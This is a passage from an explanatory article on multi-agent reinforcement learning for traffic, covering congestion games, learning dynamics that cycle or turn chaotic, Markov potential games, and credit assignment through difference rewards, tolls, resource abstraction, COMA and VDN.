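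The choice of settings is a bigger weakness. The five algorithms that failed were also the only five that used a replay memory. IPPO and MAPPO learn only from recent trips, and they limit how much one update can change a policy, which makes each learner's behaviour more stable for the others. Outdated memories are therefore a plausible cause of the failures, but the algorithms differ in other ways and the experiment cannot separate the causes. Matignon and colleagues found that learning is sensitive to such settings, so a shorter memory or a different exploration schedule might have helped some of the five succeed. IDQN can learn this network, since it reached the optimum in roughly 400 days when the follow-up paper added the delay that a vehicle causes to others to its reward. MAPPO came close after about 100 days with the same change.

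The table of results gives an average of 39.5 seconds for a centralised version of IPPO, which is hard to believe because the best possible average is supposed to be 53.1. If the two figures cover the same vehicles, one of them must be wrong. The label is also puzzling, because the I in IPPO stands for "independent". The main finding doesn't depend on this entry, but the entry is a reason not to rely on small differences elsewhere in the table.

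The 22 years matter only if the cars learn on the road. A company would presumably train them in a simulator first, where 8,000 days pass quickly. Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, the revised version of the study, that simulated training cannot be relied on entirely, because no accurate model of human route choice exists. They also warn that training in a real city could destabilise traffic and increase emissions, and that human drivers would adapt to the AVs in unpredictable ways. The jump from 54.0 to 72.3 seconds partly supports them, since it shows how much can depend on what the humans do. But the humans in that run were simulated too, with the kind of model the researchers consider unreliable, so the size of the effect on a real street is unknown.

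The revised study adds the road network of Ingolstadt to address the objection that one crossing can't represent a city. The AVs did not converge on the optimum there either, and travel times kept fluctuating. They may still have learned something useful. In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues reported that selfish AVs had shorter trips than human drivers on real road networks, but that in Ingolstadt they lengthened other vehicles' trips by 1.7 per cent.

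Psarou also explains why the group studies learning when other methods can calculate good routes. Programs that solve for equilibria directly don't scale to large numbers of vehicles and routes, and classical transport planning methods treat traffic as a continuous flow rather than as individual vehicles that make decisions. The revised paper argues that city authorities should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and evaluate the algorithms that car companies propose. It does not call for companies to give up learned routing.

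## Will many learners settle into a stable traffic pattern?

In the simplest model of route choice, drivers who keep switching to faster roads always reach a stable pattern, as long as they switch one at a time. If many adjust at once, the outcome depends on how strongly they react and how much traffic there is. They may settle, alternate between two patterns forever, or keep changing routes unpredictably.

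### One switch at a time

The economist Robert Rosenthal proved the result about single switches in 1973. It applies when the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. For each road, take the travel time it would have with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number, and add these up. The sum over all roads is called the potential:

Φ = Σ [ cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(kₑ) ]

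The sum runs over all roads e, kₑ is the number of drivers on road e, and cₑ(k) is the travel time on road e when k drivers use it.

Suppose a driver leaves a road with k users for one with m users. The potential loses the term c(k), the driver's travel time on the old road, and gains c(m + 1), the driver's travel time on the new one. So the potential changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time, and every switch that saves the driver time lowers the potential. Since there are only finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, these switches must eventually end. At that point no driver can save time by switching alone, so the drivers have reached a user equilibrium.

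For example, four drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road equals its number of users. All four start on the first road.

| Drivers on each road | Potential | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 8 |

The first driver to switch cuts their travel time from 4 to 1, and the potential falls by 3. The second cuts theirs from 3 to 2, and the potential falls by 1. After that, no driver can shorten their trip by switching.

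If all four switch at once, each expects a travel time of 1 on the empty road but finds the other three there too, so the potential is still 10. The next day they all have the same reason to switch back, so they alternate forever. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) describes the same alternation with two drivers.

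A low potential doesn't always mean little delay. On Pigou's two roads, the potential is 500.5 when all 1,000 drivers crowd onto the narrow road and 625.25 at the system optimum, so selfish switching leads away from the optimum. Rosenthal's argument also gives no useful limit on how long drivers take to reach an equilibrium. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* that finding such an equilibrium is "PLS-complete" in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. An efficient method exists if all drivers share the same start and destination.

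### Step size and demand

Most learning programs change their choices gradually, so they should overshoot less than the four drivers. A standard example is multiplicative weights, in which each driver picks a road at random according to a set of probabilities. The driver then multiplies each road's probability by exp(−η × its travel time) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Slow roads become less likely, and the step size η sets how fast this happens.

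Suppose a very large number of drivers, with total demand N, use this rule on two identical roads whose travel time equals their load. If a share x of the drivers takes the first road, the travel times are Nx and N(1 − x), and the odds of taking the first road the next day are

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · exp[−ηN(2x − 1)]

The even split, x = 1/2, stays as it is. To find out whether it is stable, suppose the split is slightly off, at x = 1/2 + d. For small d, the logarithm of the odds is approximately 4d, and the exponent is −2ηNd. This gives 4d′ ≈ 4d − 2ηNd, or

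d′ ≈ (1 − ηN/2) · d

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the even split is stable when ηN is below 4. With ηN = 1, the deviation halves every day. With ηN = 3, it also halves, but the drivers overshoot and the busier road changes daily. With ηN = 5, each overshoot is one and a half times as large as the last, so a road with 51 per cent of the traffic has 48.5 per cent the next day and about 52.3 per cent the day after.

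The threshold, ηN = 4, corresponds to a fairly strong reaction: a driver who saw one road full and the other empty would change the odds of choosing one over the other by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. More traffic makes such reactions more likely even if the learning rule stays the same, because it widens the difference in travel time between a full road and an empty one.

The same calculation works for other travel-time functions if N is multiplied by the extra time that one more unit of traffic adds near the even split. The largest stable step is therefore much smaller on roads close to capacity, where each car adds a lot of delay. Larger steps are stable if drivers don't all react on the same day. If a random tenth reconsider each day, the daily correction is a tenth as large and the limit rises to ηN = 40.

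### Cycles and chaos

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) showed that, on two identical roads with ηN up to 4, traffic reaches the even split from any starting point at which both roads have some traffic. Above that threshold, it settles into a two-day cycle from almost every starting point. With ηN = 5, about 86 per cent of drivers take the first road one day and about 14 per cent the next.

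Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found this cycle with two drivers, whose probabilities follow the same formula with ηN = 5. Two drivers cause little congestion, so the example needed a huge step, which shrinks a road's probability by a factor of e¹⁰ for each unit of cost. Chotibut and colleagues proved that any fixed step, however small, has the same effect if demand is high enough.

If one road slows down more steeply than the other, traffic becomes chaotic when demand is high enough. Suppose the travel times are 0.6 and 1.4 times the load, so that 70 per cent of the traffic uses the first road at equilibrium. This equilibrium becomes unstable at ηN of about 4.8. As demand rises further, a two-day cycle appears, then a four-day cycle, and finally chaos in the sense defined by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. There are then cycles of every length, and uncountably many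 starting points from which the traffic never settles into any cycle. Traffic patterns from two such points repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other, but always separate later.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that each road's long-run average share of traffic is exactly its equilibrium share, whether the traffic is stable, cyclical or chaotic. A planner who looked only at annual traffic counts would therefore miss any cycles or chaos.

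The cycling increases total travel time, because a road that is nearly full one day and nearly empty the next delays far more people than one that is always half full. In the cycle with ηN = 5, the average trip takes about 0.75N instead of 0.5N, so total travel time is 50 per cent above the optimum. As demand grows, it approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value. The price of anarchy on these roads is 1, since the equilibrium is also the system optimum, but it doesn't measure delays in traffic that never reaches equilibrium. A driver who took the same road every day would average 0.5N, a third less than the learners.

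The basic model assumes that all drivers use the same step and know the travel time even on the road they didn't take. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to more roads, other cost functions and drivers with different steps. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that chaos can arise even in a large, diverse population with strongly aligned interests, and can make every individual worse off. Human commuters are probably further from the unstable range than a fleet whose cars all receive the same update overnight, because many commuters rarely reconsider their route.

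### Calming the learners

Palaiopanos and colleagues found that a small change to the rule prevents the cycles. If drivers multiply a road's probability by 1 − η × cost instead of by the exponential, each round of simultaneous updates lowers the expected potential until the probabilities stop changing. The result is an equilibrium if every road starts with a positive probability and the rule's resting points are isolated. The step η can differ between drivers and only has to keep the multiplier positive. The limit on the step therefore depends on demand, and a road whose cost can reach N requires a step below 1/N.

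Another option is to shrink the step over time, for example to 1/√n on day n. In the model with 1,000 drivers and travel times equal to the load, ηN then falls below 4 only after 62,500 days, or about 171 years. Chotibut and colleagues add that traffic can stay chaotic forever if demand grows in proportion to √n. Dividing all travel times by N makes the threshold easier to meet, but a driver with the same step then reacts N times more weakly to each minute of delay.

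In November 2026, Michou and colleagues published a method that makes drivers' current probabilities of choosing each route converge. Earlier guarantees for drivers with similar information covered only the average over the whole learning period. The method assumes that all drivers have the same routes to choose from and that travel times rise with every extra user. It aims for the equilibrium in which every driver uses the same probabilities. Simple learning can drift away from this equilibrium because two drivers both gain if they favour different roads. The method therefore adds a penalty that pulls each driver's probabilities towards the group average. Drivers can estimate that average without communicating if they know how many drivers there are and how many used each road on their own route.

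The guaranteed limit on what any driver could expect to save by switching routes shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(1/3) after t days, so halving it takes eight times as long. The equilibrium is also not always the best one. Two drivers who each choose at random between two identical roads will meet half the time, so their average delay is 1.5 each instead of the 1 they would have on separate roads. With N drivers the loss is only one part in N, so it hardly matters in heavy traffic.

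The larger weakness is that everyone has to use the method. Michou and colleagues consider a learner whose only opponent always takes road A. The learner's loss would be 1 on road B and 2 on road A, so it should always take B. But the penalty pulls it towards its opponent's choice, and with a penalty weight of 2 it ends up on A half the time. A city where learning cars share the roads with drivers who always take the same route would have many such opponents. Michou and colleagues suggest that a learner should track its losses and drop the penalty if they grow too large.

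### When today's choices change tomorrow's traffic

In the models so far, each day begins with empty roads, whatever happened the day before. But each action at a traffic light also changes the queues at the lights in the next step. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the potential to such settings by studying Markov potential games. These are Markov games with a function Φ of all the policies such that, whenever one learner changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that learner's expected total reward.

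In policy gradient methods, each learner slightly adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that increases its own expected reward. In a Markov potential game, that direction also increases the potential Φ, which rises here because learners maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs. When all learners adjust at once, their changes add up to a single uphill step on Φ, and if that step is small enough, it cannot overshoot and lower Φ.

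Leonardos and colleagues proved that the learners at some point reach an approximate equilibrium, where no learner can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The number of updates needed grows with 1/ε² if the learners know their gradients exactly, and with 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from experience, so halving ε takes 4 times as many updates in the first case and 64 times as many in the second. With exact gradients, the permitted step size is inversely proportional to the number of learners, just as the limit on η shrinks with demand. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners will reach. It also assumes that each learner sees the full state and has a separate probability for every action in every state, which is impossible in a city.

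The guaranteed step size is extremely conservative. In an experiment with eight learners and four locations, the theory allowed a step of about 10⁻⁸, but steps of 10⁻⁴ led to the same equilibrium in all ten runs. Steps of 10⁻³ did not converge reliably. Unlike drivers, these learners earned more reward when they shared a location, but all eight lost reward if more than four gathered in one place. They learned to split evenly between the two most popular locations.

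A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the learners' actions don't conflict within any single state. In one of the paper's examples, learner A receives a reward of 2 in the first state and nothing in the second, and learner B the reverse, whatever they do. The state changes whenever their actions differ. In the first state, A therefore gains by matching B's action and B gains by choosing a different one, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Two neighbouring traffic lights could have a similar conflict if each were rewarded only for its own queues and their joint choices decided where the next queue formed.

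The paper gives two conditions, either of which rules this out when each state on its own is a potential game. The first is that the learners' actions do not affect the next state. The second is a technical restriction on the part of each learner's reward that depends only on the others, which lights that all receive the same global reward satisfy automatically.

Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, relaxes the definition so that Φ may be wrong by up to α. Learners observe the state and their own costs, and they update as they go, without restarting the environment. The guarantee bounds the most that a learner could gain by changing policy alone, averaged over time. This average falls roughly in proportion to 1/T^(2/15) over T time steps, down to a floor that depends on α and other fixed errors. Halving the part above the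 floor takes about 180 times as many steps. The result is theoretically interesting because the conditions are so realistic, but the rate is far too slow to be useful to a city.

### Independent Q-learning at traffic lights

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control*, study traffic lights that each run ordinary Q-learning. Each light observes whether the queue in each incoming lane is short, medium or long, and which phase is next in a fixed order. It then sets the green time to 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Its penalty is the average level of the queues at its own and neighbouring junctions.

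The paper concludes that the estimates of all the lights converge under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as a single learner's. The proof combines the estimates into one long list and compares the expected update for two different lists. The expected costs cancel, so the difference between the updated lists is at most the old difference times the discount factor. Since that factor is below 1, repeated updates bring any two lists together.

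But the costs cancel only if they are the same for both lists. The proof assumes that each light's expected cost and transition probabilities depend only on its own state and action. They also depend on what the neighbours do, as stated earlier in the paper, and the neighbours choose their actions from estimates in the same list. A different list can therefore change the neighbours' actions, and with them the light's expected cost. A convergence proof would have to deal with this non-stationarity, so the proof does not establish the result for lights that adapt to each other.

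A version of the argument might work if every light chose its green times with fixed probabilities throughout training. Each light would then face a stationary environment, but it would learn to respond to neighbours that act at random, which they would stop doing once training ended. Even a correct proof of convergence would not show that traffic flows well. In the climbing game, two lights that stay at B and B have converged without reaching the best joint outcome.

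### Crossings, departure times and queues

Rosenthal's formula treats each road separately, which is wrong wherever traffic on one road delays traffic on another. At a give-way sign, for example, the delay on the minor road depends on the traffic on the major one. Drivers can still settle into a stable pattern despite this. If there are only two routes and all drivers are interchangeable, the number of drivers on one route describes the whole pattern, and adding up the gains and losses from successive switches gives a potential. However, the potential can have several low points, and drivers who switch one at a time may end up at a bad one.

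The order of departure does more damage, because it means that drivers are no longer interchangeable. Suppose route 0 takes 50 seconds and route 1 takes 60, and cars on route 0 must give way where the routes cross. If the two drivers choose different routes, the one on route 0 has to wait: 15 seconds if it is the driver who left first, and 20 seconds if it is the one who left later. Both start on route 0, and they switch in turn:

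- The early driver moves to route 1 and loses 10 seconds.
- The late driver, who now takes 70 seconds on route 0, moves to route 1 and gains 10.
- The early driver returns to route 0 and loses 5 seconds.
- The late driver returns to route 0 and gains 10.

They are back where they started, but the changes add up to a net gain of 5 seconds. An exact potential would need two values, 5 seconds apart, for the same choice of routes, so none exists. These two drivers can still settle, since neither would want to leave if both were on the same route. But without a potential, drivers in larger networks might keep repeating a cycle of switches, each of which saves time for the driver who makes it. The crossing with 22 drivers has the same kind of one-sided delay.

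Long queues cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A queue that blocks the junction behind it delays drivers who never meant to use that road. It also violates an assumption of Etesami's results for congestion games, that the state of each resource evolves independently of the others. Because travel times rise steeply once a junction is blocked, learning steps that were small enough in light traffic may become too large.

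The theory still holds when junctions are blocked if the lights share a global reward. That reward is an exact potential for their game, however the queues interact. Policy gradient learners that observed the whole network and took small enough steps would still approach an equilibrium, though possibly a poor one.

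## How can a learner tell what its own action contributed?

A global reward gives every traffic light in a city the same goal, but it makes each light's own effect hard to detect. Suppose 100 lights each receive a reward equal to minus the total number of waiting cars, and one light finds a phase that lowers the total by 3 cars. If the number of cars waiting at each of the other 99 junctions varies independently between trials with a standard deviation of about 3, the total has a standard deviation of about 3 × √99, or 30 cars. The light has to try the phase about 100 times before the standard error of its average reward falls to 3 cars, the size of the improvement. With 1,000 lights, it would need about 1,000 tries.

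Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Older solutions change the reward to reflect each learner's own contribution. Newer ones keep the global reward and train a neural network to estimate the contributions.

### Alignment and sensitivity

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out much of the theory at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defined two properties that a learner's reward should have. A reward is factored, or aligned with the system's goal, if a learner never lowers the global reward by raising its own while the others behave as before. Learnability, or sensitivity, is the effect of the learner's own action on its reward divided by the effect of everyone else's actions on it.

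*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares the problem to paying employees in stock options. Options align employees' interests with the company's, but they work better in small companies, because in a large one an employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

A global reward is not very sensitive to any one learner's action. A local reward, such as minus the queue at a light's own junction, is much more sensitive but often badly aligned with the performance of the whole system, since a light can shorten its own queue by sending cars into its neighbour's. Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008) explain in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* that alignment and sensitivity tend to conflict, because a reward that reflects the whole system's performance usually also reflects what everyone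 else did.

The difference reward is a way to get most of both. For learner i, it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G is the global reward, z describes what all the learners do, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with learner i removed. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

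G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on learner i's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, which makes Dᵢ factored. Dᵢ is also more sensitive to the action than G is, because anything learner i doesn't influence, such as a queue on the far side of the city, appears in both G(z) and G(z₋ᵢ) and cancels out instead of adding noise.

Difference rewards also make G an exact potential for the learners' game, even at a crossing with a give-way sign, where a game in which each learner minimizes its own travel time may have no potential. Learners that switch one at a time to increase their difference rewards will therefore settle eventually, but they can get stuck at a poor outcome, as in the climbing game, so Wolpert and Tumer promise only a local maximum of the global reward.

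### A crowded beach

The beach problem is a standard test for these rewards. In the version that Malialis and colleagues use, 100 agents share six beach sections, each with a capacity of 6. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves to an adjacent section. A section with x agents has the value x·e^(−x/6), which rises until x = 6 and then falls towards zero. The local reward is the value of the agent's own section, and the global reward is the sum of all six sections' values.

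If the agents spread out evenly, with 16 or 17 in each section, the total is about 6.2. The best possible total is 11.04. It requires 6 agents in each of five sections and the other 70 in the last one, which is then worth almost nothing.

Suppose the agents have reached this optimum, and one of the 70 considers moving to a section of 6.

| Reward | Stay in the crowd | Move to a section of 6 |
|---|---|---|
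| Local | 0.0006 | 2.18 |
| Global | 11.037 | 11.010 |
| Difference | −0.0001 | −0.027 |

With the local reward, every agent in the crowd gains by moving, so agents keep leaving until all the sections are equally crowded and the total has fallen to about 6.2. With the difference reward, moving lowers both the agent's reward and the whole beach's total by 0.027, so the agent stays and the total remains optimal.

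The global reward would also keep the agent in place if the agent could detect the loss from moving. But if one other agent moves from another section of 6 into the crowd at the same time, the total falls by a further 0.034. With an exploration rate of 5 per cent, about five of the 100 agents act at random at every step. The difference reward excludes most of this noise because it changes only when an agent enters or leaves the learner's own section.

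Difference rewards can also break up an even split. If an agent moves from one section of 17 agents to another, making 18 there, its difference reward rises from −0.112 to −0.104, because an extra visitor does less damage where the beach is already very crowded. Agents can therefore keep moving into one section while the others empty.

Wolpert and colleagues had tested difference rewards on a very similar problem, with 168 agents who each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x guests is again worth x·e^(−x/6). After 2,000 simulated weeks, agents with difference rewards had an average total of 13.05, close to the maximum of 13.24, while agents with the global reward reached 6.01. When agents instead received an equal share of their own night's value, they spread evenly over the week and reached only 3.25. Agents with the global reward did reach the optimum, but only after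 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards took.

In the 2008 paper, Tumer and colleagues moved the problem to a road where 1,000 drivers each choose one of nine departure times. Each time slot has a capacity of 250, and drivers beyond that number stay on the road and add to the traffic facing those who leave later. Across the experiments, difference rewards achieved 93 to 96 per cent of the best possible performance, local rewards 48 to 72 per cent, and the global reward 63 to 68 per cent. The global reward's results were barely better than choosing at random. In one experiment, drivers with local rewards improved for about 70 episodes and then got worse, as too many of them learned to choose the most popular times.

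Tumer and colleagues also tried rewarding each driver for arriving on time. When congestion cleared slowly, drivers with difference rewards arrived on time more often than drivers rewarded only for their own punctuality. But a single driver might still gain by ignoring the software's advice, and the paper has no mechanism to prevent this.

### Difference rewards as tolls

Economists have long proposed removing this temptation with a marginal-cost toll, which charges each driver for the delay their trip causes others. A difference reward includes the same charge, as Pigou's two-road example shows.

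The global reward there is minus the total travel time. When x drivers use the narrow road, each needs x/1000 minutes, so together they need x²/1000. Without one of them, the total would be (x − 1)²/1000. That driver's difference reward is therefore

D = −[x² − (x − 1)²]/1000 = −x/1000 − (x − 1)/1000

The term x/1000 is the driver's own travel time. The term (x − 1)/1000 is the marginal cost, the total delay the driver causes the x − 1 other drivers on the road, at a thousandth of a minute each. On the wide road, drivers don't delay each other, so D is always −1.

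The 500th driver on the narrow road has a difference reward of −0.999 and is slightly better off there than on the wide road. A 501st would have −1.001 and be slightly worse off. Drivers with difference rewards therefore stop at 500, which is the system optimum. Selfish drivers would also stop at 500 if they paid a toll worth (x − 1)/1000 minutes to use the narrow road. With 500 drivers on it, the toll is worth about 30 seconds, which nearly cancels the road's time advantage.

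The same charge resolves the Braess paradox. With the traffic split evenly, each load-dependent road takes half a minute to travel and has a marginal-cost toll of another half minute. Each original route therefore costs a driver 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 minutes. The shortcut route uses both load-dependent roads, so it also costs 4 × 0.5 = 2 minutes, and nobody gains by taking it. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, tested a learned version on simulated data networks, where it almost always avoided the paradox. Conventional shortest-path routing had costs up to 32 per cent higher, even though it received exact information about delays that the learners had to estimate.

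For a route over several roads, *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) writes the reward as

r = −Σ [ cₑ(vₑ) + vₑ · c′ₑ(vₑ) ]

The sum runs over the roads on the route, vₑ is the traffic on road e, cₑ is its travel time, and c′ₑ is the extra time that one more vehicle adds for each user. This formula needs no extra simulation, but it assumes that traffic on one road doesn't delay vehicles on another. When that assumption is false, as at a give-way sign, a designer has to simulate the traffic again without the vehicle. Psarou and colleagues do this for cars in simulated cities, with an adjustable weight on the marginal cost.

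Difference rewards avoid some of the problems with tolls. One is that drivers have to pay tolls, and on Pigou's roads the payments use up the entire gain. For each driver on the narrow road, the travel time and toll together are equivalent to about 1 minute of travel, the same as on the wide road and the same as before the toll. Only whoever receives the money is better off. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof that marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement whenever travel times rise linearly with traffic and the tolls count as a cost. In a learner's reward the toll is only a number, so nobody loses any money.

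Human drivers also differ in how much they value their time, and according to the same paper, ordinary marginal-cost pricing then fails to produce the optimum. *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) presents a learning method for drivers with differing preferences. A company that programs its own cars can give them all the same value of time.

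Another problem with both tolls and difference rewards is that they can leave learners at an outcome worse than the optimum. *Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (2020) describes a small network with different types of vehicle in which marginal-cost tolls permit an equilibrium with a total cost of 23.6, although the optimum is 23. Drivers can get stuck at this equilibrium for much the same reason as the lights in the climbing game.

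### Grouping the resources

In the beach problem, the difference reward gives an agent in the crowd the right incentive, but a very weak one. Malialis and colleagues proposed resource abstraction to strengthen it. The designer sorts the sections into groups. An agent in a section that is not over capacity receives the ordinary local reward. In an overcrowded section, it receives a penalty that treats its whole group as one large section:

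A = −X · e^(−X/C)

Here X is the number of agents in the group and C is the group's total capacity.

Suppose sections 1 and 2 form one group, section 3 a second, and sections 4 to 6 a third. The crowd of 70 is in section 3, where each agent's penalty is only −0.0006. If one of these agents moves to section 2, that section becomes overcrowded and its group has 13 agents with a capacity of 12, so the agent receives −4.40. If it moves to section 4 instead, it receives −6.61. The difference reward for either move is −0.027, so even the smaller penalty is about 160 times as large.

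Malialis and colleagues compared the rewards over 10,000 episodes of five moves each. All seven groupings they tried beat the difference reward, which never reached the optimum. The grouping in the example did best, reaching 11.04. Difference rewards caught up only when agents had at least 15 moves per episode. In a larger test with 1,000 agents and 20 sections, each with a capacity of 18, the best possible total was 125.82. With five moves per episode, all but one of the groupings beat the difference reward. With 10 or 20 moves, the grouping they selected came close to the optimum.

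Malialis and colleagues also used a version of the traffic lane problem, which Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2009) introduced in *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem*. In this version, 500 cars choose between nine lanes, with capacities from 9 to 167 and weights of 1, 5 or 10 that represent how desirable each lane is. A lane with weight w and capacity c is worth w/e when it has at most c cars, and w·e^(−x/c) when the number of cars, x, is greater than c. The lanes have room for 609 cars in total, so all 500 can fit without any lane going over capacity, which gives the optimum of 17.66.

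Local rewards fail here because they draw too many cars into the desirable lanes. A car prefers a lane of weight 10 to an uncrowded lane of weight 5 until the better lane reaches 1.69 times its capacity, where 10·e^(−x/c) falls to 5/e. The total at that equilibrium is only about 12.1. The difference reward is zero in any lane that stays within its capacity and negative in an overcrowded one, so a car has no reason to crowd into a popular lane.

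In the experiments, difference rewards and resource abstraction both did far better than local or global rewards, and abstraction did best. It still did best when a quarter of the drivers ignored the software and stayed in their original lanes. When simulated accidents halved the capacity of two lanes and changed which lanes were popular, performance dropped but recovered completely with the same grouping as before.

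With 1,000 cars, some congestion is unavoidable. The best total is 17.33, with 558 cars in a lane of weight 1 and every other lane exactly full. Malialis and colleagues again found that abstraction performed best. These tests show that the method can coordinate many learners, but they are much simpler than real traffic because the lanes have no length or junctions, and a car's choice affects only the lane it is in.

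### The experiment repeated

Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the beach experiment with 100 agents and could not confirm that abstraction was better. In their runs, the difference reward was among the best methods and matched the most successful groupings, whereas in the original study it had stopped improving at around 8.

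They also found an error in the formula for the difference reward printed in the 2016 paper:

Printed: x·e^(−x/6) − x·e^(−(x−1)/6)

Correct: x·e^(−x/6) − (x − 1)·e^(−(x−1)/6)

The mistake makes the printed expression equal to −0.18 times the local reward, so agents that followed it would seek out the most overcrowded section. Nearly all of them would end up in one place, and the total would be close to zero instead of 8. The original program therefore probably used a different formula, and the reason for the disagreement remains unclear. A later copy of the paper by Malialis and colleagues has the correct formula and still ranks difference rewards below abstraction.

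Rădulescu and colleagues also explain why some groupings work better than others. The penalty for starting to overcrowd a section is about 2 if the section is on its own and about 11 if it belongs to a group of five, so agents crowd into the smallest group. This is ideal in the beach problem, where the best solution is to overcrowd a single section, but the designer has to know that solution in advance to choose the groups.

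The road network problem tests a case where resources depend on each other. Fifty agents travel from A to D by one of three paths, ABD, ACD or ABCD, so each agent adds traffic to two or three roads. In one version, each road has a capacity of 5 and is worth x·e^(−x/5) when x agents use it.

The maximum total is 5.22, which can be reached by sending 42 agents along ABD and 4 along each of the other two paths. AB and BD are then heavily overcrowded, AC and BC carry 4 agents each, and CD is moderately overcrowded with 8. No road is exactly at capacity. Resource abstraction cannot express this allocation, because it pushes agents to fill roads to capacity and put everyone else in the smallest group.

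Difference rewards reached the optimum, but none of the groupings that Rădulescu and colleagues tried did, whether they grouped whole paths or individual roads. Grouping ABD with ACD and keeping ABCD separate did worse than plain local or global rewards. When they switched to the reward from the traffic lane problem, with different weights and capacities, both that grouping and difference rewards reached the optimum. A designer would therefore have to know quite a lot about the best solution before choosing a grouping.

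This is fairly strong evidence that difference rewards are the safer choice, though the network has only five roads. The network also makes the calculation easy, because each road's value follows a known formula and the program only has to subtract one agent from each road on the path.

### Estimating the counterfactual

In realistic traffic, no simple formula gives what the total delay would have been without a particular vehicle. A designer can rerun the simulation without it, but has to do this separately for every learner. Psarou and colleagues calculate that 400 cars training for 10,000 simulated days would need four million extra runs. Removing a learner that controls a junction may also make no sense, because the junction still has to do something. The designer must then choose a default action to compare with, such as keeping the current phase.

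Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that avoids both problems. Like MAPPO, it uses a critic during training. COMA's critic estimates the future global reward Q(s, u) from the full state s and the actions u of all the agents. For each agent a, COMA compares the action it took with the average over all the actions it could have taken:

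Aₐ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πₐ(u′ | τₐ) · Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′))

The sum runs over agent a's possible actions u′, while the other agents' actions, u₋ₐ, stay fixed. The term πₐ(u′ | τₐ) is the probability that agent a chooses u′ given its past observations and actions, τₐ. Training makes the action more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a light can give green to the north–south road or the east–west road. Given what the other lights are doing, the critic estimates future rewards of −40 for north–south and −50 for east–west. The light currently chooses north–south 70 per cent of the time, so the average estimate is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−50) = −43. Subtracting this average from each estimate gives north–south a score of +3 and east–west a score of −7. If a bad decision elsewhere in the city lowered both estimates by 20, the average would also fall by 20 and the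 scores would stay the same.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer had proposed comparing an action with the agent's average action, under the name "aristocrat utility". They saw a practical difficulty: the average depends on the agent's policy, so the reward changes whenever the agent learns. COMA avoids this by using the average only as a baseline, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. The baseline therefore reduces noise in the policy updates without changing their average direction.

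COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. For 16 junctions with eight phases each, it needs only eight outputs, whereas a critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 8¹⁶.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles in the video game StarCraft, where it clearly outperformed other methods of its type. However, its scores can only be as accurate as the critic, and a critic that must evaluate all agents' actions together is hard to train. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) consider training one impractical for more than a handful of agents. They add that COMA can learn only from experience gathered with the current policies, so it needs a lot of new data.

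### Splitting up a shared value

Instead of judging each action against an alternative, a program can learn to split the value of the joint action between the agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest version, VDN. They wanted to prevent what they call the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do useful work and its partner learns to do very little. VDN represents the value of a joint action as a sum:

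Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + Q₂(τ₂, u₂) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

Each agent has its own network, which computes a value from only that agent's observations and action. Training works as in ordinary Q-learning, except that it compares only the sum of these values with the global reward. The individual networks adjust until the sum fits, so nobody has to specify what each agent contributed. To find the best joint action, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and the program never has to compare joint actions.

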